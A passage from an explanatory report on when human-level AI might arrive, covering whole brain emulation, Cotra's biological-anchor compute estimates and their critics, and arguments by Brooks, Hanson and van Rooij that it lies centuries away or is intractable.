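where $L$ is lift, $S$ is the area of the wing, $V$ is the speed of the air, $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ is a constant. The accepted value of $k$ was too high, and the Wrights corrected it. They could then calculate roughly how much wing and engine they needed before building anything. AI has scaling laws, but these predict how well a model will guess the next token, and nobody has a formula that turns that into the ability to do a nurse's job.

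The Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. They kept the wing but dropped the flapping and the feathers, and aerodynamic theory helped them see which features they needed. Flight may not be a typical case of engineers reproducing something found in nature. It evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Fusion also occurs in nature, in stars, but after decades of work engineers still haven't built a commercial fusion power plant.

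Kokotajlo calls the analogy weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of more cases. These objections don't refute his narrower claim that someone who expects a long wait has to name a specific property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers won't work it out soon. Sample efficiency is the candidate he takes most seriously. The claim about size and training time is weaker because it assumes we already know which quantities matter, and someone in 1895 could easily have picked the wrong ones.

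### Copying a brain directly

If nobody knows which parts of the brain matter, one response is to copy all of it. Whole brain emulation has four steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
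3. **Model.** Researchers give each neuron and synapse an equation, and set the numbers in it from the map and from recordings of living brains.
4. **Run.** A computer works through the equations, taking input from a real or simulated body and sending commands back.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation has to do it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

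The fruit fly is the most advanced test of all four steps. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the first version took 33 person-years of correction by hand. The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model. Each neuron follows an equation of roughly this form:

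$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_0) + \text{input}$$

The voltage $V$ rises with input and leaks back towards its resting value $V_0$ at a rate set by $\tau$. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses between the two neurons times a single constant used for the whole brain, with a positive sign for excitation and a negative sign for inhibition.

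When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, which a real fly does when it finds something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), reports that experiments on live flies confirmed some of these predictions but not others. It also stresses that little of the model was measured directly. The map supplies the layout and the synapse counts. Another program estimated from the images whether each connection excites or inhibits, and the model gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant because nobody can measure them all.

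In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on Shiu's and that Eon hadn't yet released the new part, which links the model to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

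A map published later in the year should make such links easier. Januszewski and Jain (2026) attribute it to the Janelia research campus, Google and partners in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, which carries commands to the body much as a spinal cord does. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single chip. Within days of the map's release, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games.

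Mineault looked into these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of those whose code he could find, the fly's wiring doesn't handle every step from sensation to movement. The fly that played the game Beat Saber, for instance, had learnt one track and barely used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learnt the task without the connectome.

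Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the state of the field for five species:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
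| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% | Tiny samples from patients |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Nobody has yet simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal, including the worm.

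The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. The original worm map cost about \$16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost around \$100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion, and probably more, since human neurons are larger and harder to trace. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with corrections alone costing \$7 billion to \$21 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons published by Asimov Press, now puts it at about five years and \$100 million, thanks to a gel that swells the tissue, coloured labels for individual neurons and better tracing software. At that rate, about \$1.40 per neuron, a human map would cost about \$120 billion. But no one has mapped a whole mouse brain this way yet.

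A map is also not enough, because it doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how it changes with learning, or what hormones and other chemicals do to the whole network. This may be a bigger problem in people than in flies. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does and varies little from fly to fly, whereas in the cortex of mammals a lot depends on learning. Researchers could get some of the missing information by recording activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult. They recommend working out how structure determines activity in small animals, then applying the rules to larger brains. A single modern chip could do the calculations for a mouse's neurons, but it lacks the memory. A simple model needs one to two terabytes, and the largest chips they considered hold 288 gigabytes.

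Chalmers's premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain has gained some support since 2010, mostly from work on flies. But scientists have had the wiring of the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and models still reproduce only some of its basic behaviours. Part of the reason may be a shortage of researchers, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Even a working method would need an adult brain to copy, since an emulated newborn would have to go through an emulated childhood.

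Emulation would be useful for producing many workers with the same skills, because a hospital could run a scan of one experienced nurse on as many computers as it could afford. It is less suited to producing intelligence beyond the human range. Chalmers observes that biological reproduction isn't obviously "extendible", because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies, and he thinks the same is true of emulation. Past a certain point, improving the emulation only makes the copy more accurate. To make the copy more intelligent, engineers would have to alter it, which would require understanding how it works.

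## How much computation does biology suggest is needed?

Some forecasters think measurements of the brain might help predict when an artificial system could match it. They take a biological quantity, such as the number of operations a brain performs while a child grows up, and use it to estimate how much compute the system would need. Such an estimate is called a biological anchor. They then work out when somebody will be able to afford that much compute.

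The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the compute needed to train "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020, meaning a model that could raise the world's economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. That differs from this report's definition of general intelligence, but the two overlap a good deal, because Cotra thought such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. As Epoch AI explains, she treats the brain as proof that the compute used to "train" it is enough to train a general intelligence. But it isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, and she ended up with six answers.

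### How fast is a brain?

Brains don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so nobody can simply measure their speed in FLOP per second. Researchers can estimate how fast a computer has to be to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of doing this. One of them counts signals. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and a signal crosses each of them somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second. That makes roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, the range is

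$$10^{13} \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad \text{to} \quad 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

Carlsmith argued that the brain's other forms of signalling wouldn't raise these numbers much. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second is enough, and he put the chance that a computer needs more than $10^{21}$ below 10%. A single H100 chip peaks at about $10^{15}$, though it would still need the right software and draws up to 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

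Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, estimates that the brain performs $10^{21}$ operations per second and calls even that an underestimate. Running one brain would then take a million H100s at full speed. *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* replies that the question is still open, partly because the most brain-like programs have never received industrial-scale engineering. As with emulation, much of the disagreement is about how much of each neuron's internal detail a computer has to reproduce.

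### One lifetime

For her lifetime anchor, Cotra took $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and supposed that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity after a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Stopping at the age of 20 gives $6 \times 10^{23}$, which is close enough.

Developers have already trained models with far more compute than the estimate for one human lifetime. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, or 0.3 lifetimes. Published estimates are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 and $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, or 20 and 500 lifetimes. However, GPT-4 learnt less from each FLOP than a child does.

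So GPT-4's shortcomings probably weren't due to doing less computation than a brain. Only the highest estimates of the brain's speed could change this conclusion. At the top of Carlsmith's signal-counting range, a lifetime of brain computation comes to $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Grok 4 used five times as much. At Dettmers's figure, a lifetime comes to $10^{30}$ FLOP, which is 2,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

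Cotra expected the raw anchor to be too low. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Neither was close to transformative. Babies may also start with priors that a model has to learn. She therefore multiplied the anchor by a thousand, to $10^{27}$. Then she cut out most of the range that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would otherwise have trained such a model and made a fortune. This moved her median to about $10^{28}$, 20 times Grok 4's total.

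The large training runs are therefore evidence against the raw anchor, which assumes that present methods learn as efficiently as a child, but not against her adjusted version. They also weaken one possible reason to expect engineering to take centuries, which is that no machine could do as much computation as a growing brain.

### All of evolution

At the other extreme, Cotra supposed that engineers would have to repeat the work of natural selection. Animals with neurons have existed for around 600 million years, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. Most of our ancestors over that time were tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as typical. About $10^{21}$ nematodes are alive at any moment, and each one's nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second:

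$$10^{16} \text{ s} \times 10^{21} \text{ worms} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), gives this anchor as $10^{45}$. That seems to be a slip, since Cotra's multiplication gives $10^{41}$.

Much of that computation was probably unnecessary. The number of worms depends on how many the soil can feed, not on how many it takes to evolve intelligence. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can still die by accident. Engineers could keep smaller populations and test them for exactly the skills they want. AlphaStar could beat most people at StarCraft after a training run that used about as much computation in total as a hundredth of a second of evolution at this rate.

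The anchor could also be far too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that it covers the animals' brains but not their environment, which engineers would also have to simulate to rerun evolution. He thinks including the environment could raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the model, which is plausible if the model is the size of a human brain. It is much less plausible for a worm that needs 10,000 FLOP per second, since a realistic simulation of the wet soil around it could easily take more computation than the worm. And if evolution needed luck that selection effects hide from us, one rerun might not be enough.

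Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate a much larger number for the history of life, $10^{50}$ to $10^{52}$, because they count "bio-ops", elementary molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ watts of sunlight. Dividing that power by the energy of a typical bond gives $10^{33}$ to $10^{35}$ bio-ops a second, and life has existed for about $10^{17}$ seconds.

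Bio-ops aren't FLOP, so this total doesn't correct Cotra's. Most of them are ordinary metabolism in plants and microbes. Even for a brain, Lloyd and Reilly reach $10^{19}$ bio-ops a second only by counting each molecule that carries a signal across a synapse, about 10,000 per signal. Counting firing neurons or synapses instead gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$, which overlaps with Carlsmith's range. A FLOP on a chip also involves many transistor switches, which nobody counts separately. The larger total would matter only if engineers had to reproduce the chemistry of life to get intelligence, and Lloyd and Reilly give no reason to think they do.

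### Networks and genomes

Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between these extremes. Three of them take the size of the model from the brain and the amount of training data from trends in machine learning. Her formula is

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $F$ is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience. $H$ is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback, and $D$ is the number of such pieces it needs.

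She set $F$ at $10^{16}$, ten times her figure for the brain. She expected a network of this kind to have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, and on her assumptions about data it would need around $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ pieces of feedback. The horizon was her largest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, but someone who starts a business may not know for years whether the plan was any good. With a horizon of one year, or $3 \times 10^7$ seconds,

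$$10^{16} \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{38} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra drew each input from a wide range and got a median of $10^{38}$. Her median was $10^{31}$ for horizons of around half a minute and $3 \times 10^{34}$ for horizons of around nine hours.

She took the long horizons seriously because people's ability to learn quickly presumably came from natural selection, which acted on animals over generations that lasted months or years. But she also listed ways to shorten the horizon. Feedback can come early, as when a parent praises a child for doing homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out. Skills that a model learns on short problems may also carry over to longer ones.

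The second of these has gone fairly well. Language models get most of their training one token at a time, yet by early 2026 they could finish some tasks that take people hours. Alexander concludes that the anchor with horizons of seconds is "ruled out", because models can already do most tasks of that length without being general intelligences. But the length of a task that a trained model can finish is different from the length of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. Success at long tasks could equally be evidence that training on short horizons works better than Cotra feared. Developers now also reward models for completing longer tasks, so it is hard to tell which kind of training produced that success.

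The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and long horizons but allows the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes, each of which grew into a large brain. Shuvaev and colleagues tested a similar approach, using small networks to generate large ones, but only on simple tasks. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a system on a large scale. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, somebody could have trained a mouse-sized model to learn new video games as fast as people do for a few million dollars, but as of 2020 nobody had.

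| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are her personal judgment. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises a review by the economist David Roodman, who mainly criticised this "ecumenical" way of combining hypotheses. According to Alexander, though, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. That makes the forecast less sensitive to the worms than critics suggest, but it also means the other anchors add little besides uncertainty.

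### Kidneys, leaves and chips

Cotra also had to guess how much worse human engineering is than nature's. Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared some devices with their natural counterparts. He found that the devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's speed was roughly comparable to a device's energy use, and a lifetime's learning to its manufacturing cost. This was one of her reasons for raising the lifetime anchor a thousandfold but setting the model's speed at only ten times a brain's.

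In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a criticism of this step from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. He quotes Cotra's estimate that current technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. That means about 300 times worse, with a range from 30 to 3,000. Her reference points included comparisons of a dialysis machine with a kidney and a solar panel with a leaf, as well as Nvidia's V100 chip.

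Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do. Photosynthesis captures 1 to 3% of the sunlight available to it, by Lloyd and Reilly's figures, while an ordinary panel converts about 20%. Computer chips, however, may be less efficient than the brain. A V100 does at most about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second on 300 watts. If the brain does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it does about 120 times as much computation per joule.

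Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Anyone who made them in 2000 or 2040 would get a very similar handicap. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, in line with recent estimates, twenty years of progress makes them $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, times as efficient. None of that would show up in a comparison between a dialysis machine and a kidney. The chip comparison does change over time, and the gap for an H100 is only about 35, but it measures hardware rather than algorithms. The objection seems right, and Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed it.

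### From FLOP to years

If the compute available to the largest training run grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{needed} / \text{available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth})}$$

Take the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of GPT-3 in 2020 as what was available, and an illustrative $10^{34}$ as what is needed. The ratio is $3.3 \times 10^{10}$, and its logarithm is 10.5. With growth of 3.6 times a year,

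$$\frac{10.5}{\log 3.6} = \frac{10.5}{0.556} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

and with growth of 10.7 times a year it is about 10 years.

Both growth rates come from Alexander's retrospective. They measure effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new method needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. In 2025 John Crox took a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson and checked its assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it had grown 10.7 times. (The number 3.6 also turns up in the same figures as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Algorithms multiplied that by about 3.)

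Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months. That is about 70% a year, which she lowered because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 this classifier was easy to match. Even a rate of 70% would have cut the 19 years only to about 16. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

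The original model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls a median of about 2050, which she had since moved to 2040. Davidson's version gave a date of 2043, which became 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's growth rates.

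The choice of anchor matters less than one might expect:

| FLOP needed | Years from 2020 at 3.6x | Years from 2020 at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{28}$ (lifetime, adjusted) | 8 | 4 |
| $10^{31}$ (short horizon) | 14 | 7 |
| $3 \times 10^{34}$ (medium horizon) | 20 | 11 |
| $10^{38}$ (long horizon) | 26 | 14 |
| $10^{41}$ (evolution) | 31 | 17 |

A thousandfold increase in the compute needed adds only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Schneider-Joseph's objection to the handicap of 300 therefore changes the timeline by two to five years, unless the true handicap is wildly different.

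Growth of only 13% a year would get from $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP in 200 years, and growth of 22% a year would reach the evolution anchor in the same time. Effective compute has recently grown many times faster than that, so the size of these anchors is not a reason to expect engineering to take centuries.

But the growth can't go on for centuries either. After 200 years at 3.6 times a year, the largest training run would use about $10^{135}$ FLOP, which exceeds the limit of $10^{120}$ operations that Lloyd and Reilly cite for everything the universe can have computed so far. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly relied on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, which is a fair complaint over long periods. The assumption is more reasonable over ten or twenty years, though it still depends on someone paying for the chips.

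The formula also assumes that compute is the only thing missing. If general intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had, or on data that nobody can collect, enough compute alone won't produce it, and the formula's date won't predict when it arrives.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the method is worthless for predicting when general intelligence will arrive. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* consists of imaginary arguments with forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and engineered systems use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's consumption from a brain's. Nobody would predict, for instance, that general intelligence will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the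 power a brain uses.

Knowing how much compute a generally intelligent machine needs would require knowing how to build it, and by then its arrival would be close anyway. Alexander's 2022 review paraphrases the conclusion as a prediction that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts general intelligence 30 years away, and that it will be as uninformative as the earlier ones.

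Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the report but thought the anchors were still useful as limits. If some method, however wasteful, would work with $10^{41}$ FLOP, then the year when that much computation becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a better method could only make the system arrive sooner. The anchor can set this limit without describing how anyone will really build the system. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection that new methods would make the estimate too late, because a latest date can be later than the actual one. The limit doesn't hold if engineers wouldn't know how to use $10^{41}$ FLOP, a possibility that Cotra covered with her last 10%.

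Alexander thinks events have partly supported both sides. Progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and he sees no change large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. The nearest candidate is the shift around 2024 to models that do much more computation while they answer, which some of Yudkowsky's defenders say is what he meant. But Yudkowsky had argued that the date would fall before 2050 either way, because existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones. Alexander now agrees with him that a date in the 2050s is implausible.

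A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation of the error, that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would then have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one study of algorithmic progress was available. Cotra does mention another, from 2013, though it pointed to similar or slower progress. The commenter answered that her 2022 update had found about five other ways to shorten the forecast, so there had been room to adjust. Nothing in the exchange shows that she adjusted her inputs to fit, and she was unusually open about which were guesses.

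A comment under Cotra's original announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, argues that even someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can use the method, by entering a very large compute requirement for 2020 and letting it fall at the rate they expect data collection to improve. A missing idea is harder to account for this way, because nobody knows how to estimate the rate of progress toward finding it.

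## Would engineering general intelligence take centuries?

Most arguments that general intelligence is a long way off rest on the claim that a necessary idea is missing, but few critics of present AI expect the wait to last centuries. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford asked leading researchers by what year human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Brooks said 2200, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date nonsense and thought machines would only be as smart as a mouse by then. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the date he was by then using in his talks.

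### Aircraft and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks (2020) compares AI research to the development of flight. Work from 1956 onwards corresponds to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects present AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel. But in his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. He argues that another hundred years of improving winged aircraft wouldn't get us there, and that someone would have to invent the rocket, which works on different principles.

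Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep our gravity well is. For a planet of fixed density, surface gravity grows in proportion to diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and at four times the width they might never be enough. The rocket equation shows how fast the problem grows:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with fuel, $m_1$ its mass without, $\Delta v$ the speed it has to gain and $v_e$ the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, and a kerosene rocket's exhaust leaves at about 3.5 km/s, so the rocket has to weigh about 15 times as much with fuel as without. The speed needed grows roughly in proportion to the planet's diameter. On a planet twice as wide, the ratio would be about 215, and on one four times as wide, about 46,000. Someone who didn't know the planet's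 size to within a factor of four couldn't tell whether reaching orbit was practical.

Brooks admits that he held his belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy explains his view but adds little evidence for it. Taken literally, it doesn't suggest centuries either. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. If deep learning's equivalent of that flight came in 2012, the same interval leads to 2078. Brooks can reply that general intelligence may be harder to reach than the Moon was, but that would leave the length of the wait unknown, as he himself says it is.

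It is also hard to tell when engineers have stopped improving an existing approach and started on a new one. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he now says that large language models fulfilled that prediction. But he stresses that they still consist of artificial neurons of a type that dates from 1960.

### What Brooks expects now

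In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews his dated forecasts about robots, cars and space travel and finds that he was on the whole a little too optimistic. He expects laboratories to try many replacements for today's artificial neurons by 2036, without a clear winner. He points out that they have a strong incentive to do so because training a large model costs billions of dollars. But in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that none of these forecasts covers what happens after the ten years.

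Brooks made his longer-range forecasts in 2018 and kept them in his mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048. He lists a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Because these are earliest dates, they conflict with Kurzweil's 2029 but are compatible with general intelligence arriving in 2060 or in 2300. The post gives no date for general intelligence itself.

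In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, set out how long new technologies usually take. A research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and neural networks needed about sixty. Software then takes twenty years or more to spread, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. Suppose somebody has the missing idea this year and it is as slow as neural networks. The demonstration would come in 2086. To get to 2300 at that pace, engineers would need

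$$\frac{2300 - 2026}{60} \approx 4.6$$

such ideas, each one starting only when the last had finished. That could happen, but Brooks would have to explain why several ideas are missing and why nobody could work on them at the same time.

A commenter on the post suggested that these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking this time is different. He has a point, but it doesn't justify treating the slowest example as typical.

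Brooks's 2019 argument from self-driving cars has a different weakness. He reasoned that a general intelligence should be able to drive, so it can't arrive before computers can drive. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join our roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks concluded that general intelligence was at least that far off. A reader pointed to other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then decades of phasing in. Brooks replied that fully autonomous driving was still 30 to 50 years away. If the reader was right, Urmson was mostly estimating how long it takes to build and sell the cars. In his 2026 post, Brooks himself warns against using the time a technology takes to spread to estimate how long it will take to work.

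### Two to four centuries

The economist Robin Hanson reached a figure of centuries more directly. In 2012 he described asking experts how far their own branch of AI had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At a steady rate, the whole distance takes

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

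This at least uses the experts' knowledge of their own fields and avoids asking them for a date. But they had to guess the total distance, which Brooks says nobody knows. The timing was also unlucky, because deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition that same year. Hanson was among the contributors to IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), and the title gives a fair idea of how widely opinions differed.

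### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer can solve large cases in a practical amount of time. They also say that any AI system built in the short run is at best a decoy.

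The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviour. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the subset appropriate in situation $s$, and $n$ measures the size of the problem. The fraction is the score she would get by guessing. The margin $\epsilon$ can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as $n$ grows. She only has to do slightly better than chance, so it would be surprising if she couldn't.

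To show that she can't, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem that is already known to be hard. You receive a stream of inputs with yes-or-no answers. You are promised that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to decide which is true. If Ingenia's method worked, you could run it on the stream and test the resulting program on new examples. The first case would be true if the program beat chance, and the second if it didn't. But deciding between the two cases is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, and if they are right, Ingenia's method doesn't exist either.

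A program can be short and still be very hard to find. For example, a program that encrypts its input with a secret 128-bit key is short and runs quickly, but there are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a preprint by a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that the argument's weak point is $\mathcal{D}$, whose meaning changes partway through. In the informal part, it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the output of an encryption program. Human behaviour is far more structured than that. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. The proof therefore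 shows that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew, but leaves open whether some method learns human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to human cognition. The same steps would "prove" that recognising the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. The argument would even "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

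To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its structure is hard to learn. The argument that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, may not be enough, because our working memory is small. We do long calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the paper may have a much easier job. The repair would also have to account for priors, since a learner with suitable assumptions can succeed where a blind search fails. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but in practice every learner makes such assumptions.

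Children are also a problem for the strong reading of the theorem. They acquire human behaviour in a few years, so the right starting point and experience are evidently enough. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution supplied the starting point and that engineers may never find it. That is possible, but the theorem doesn't show it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that engineers will succeed, either.

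### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that general intelligence is beyond any computer. In outline:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
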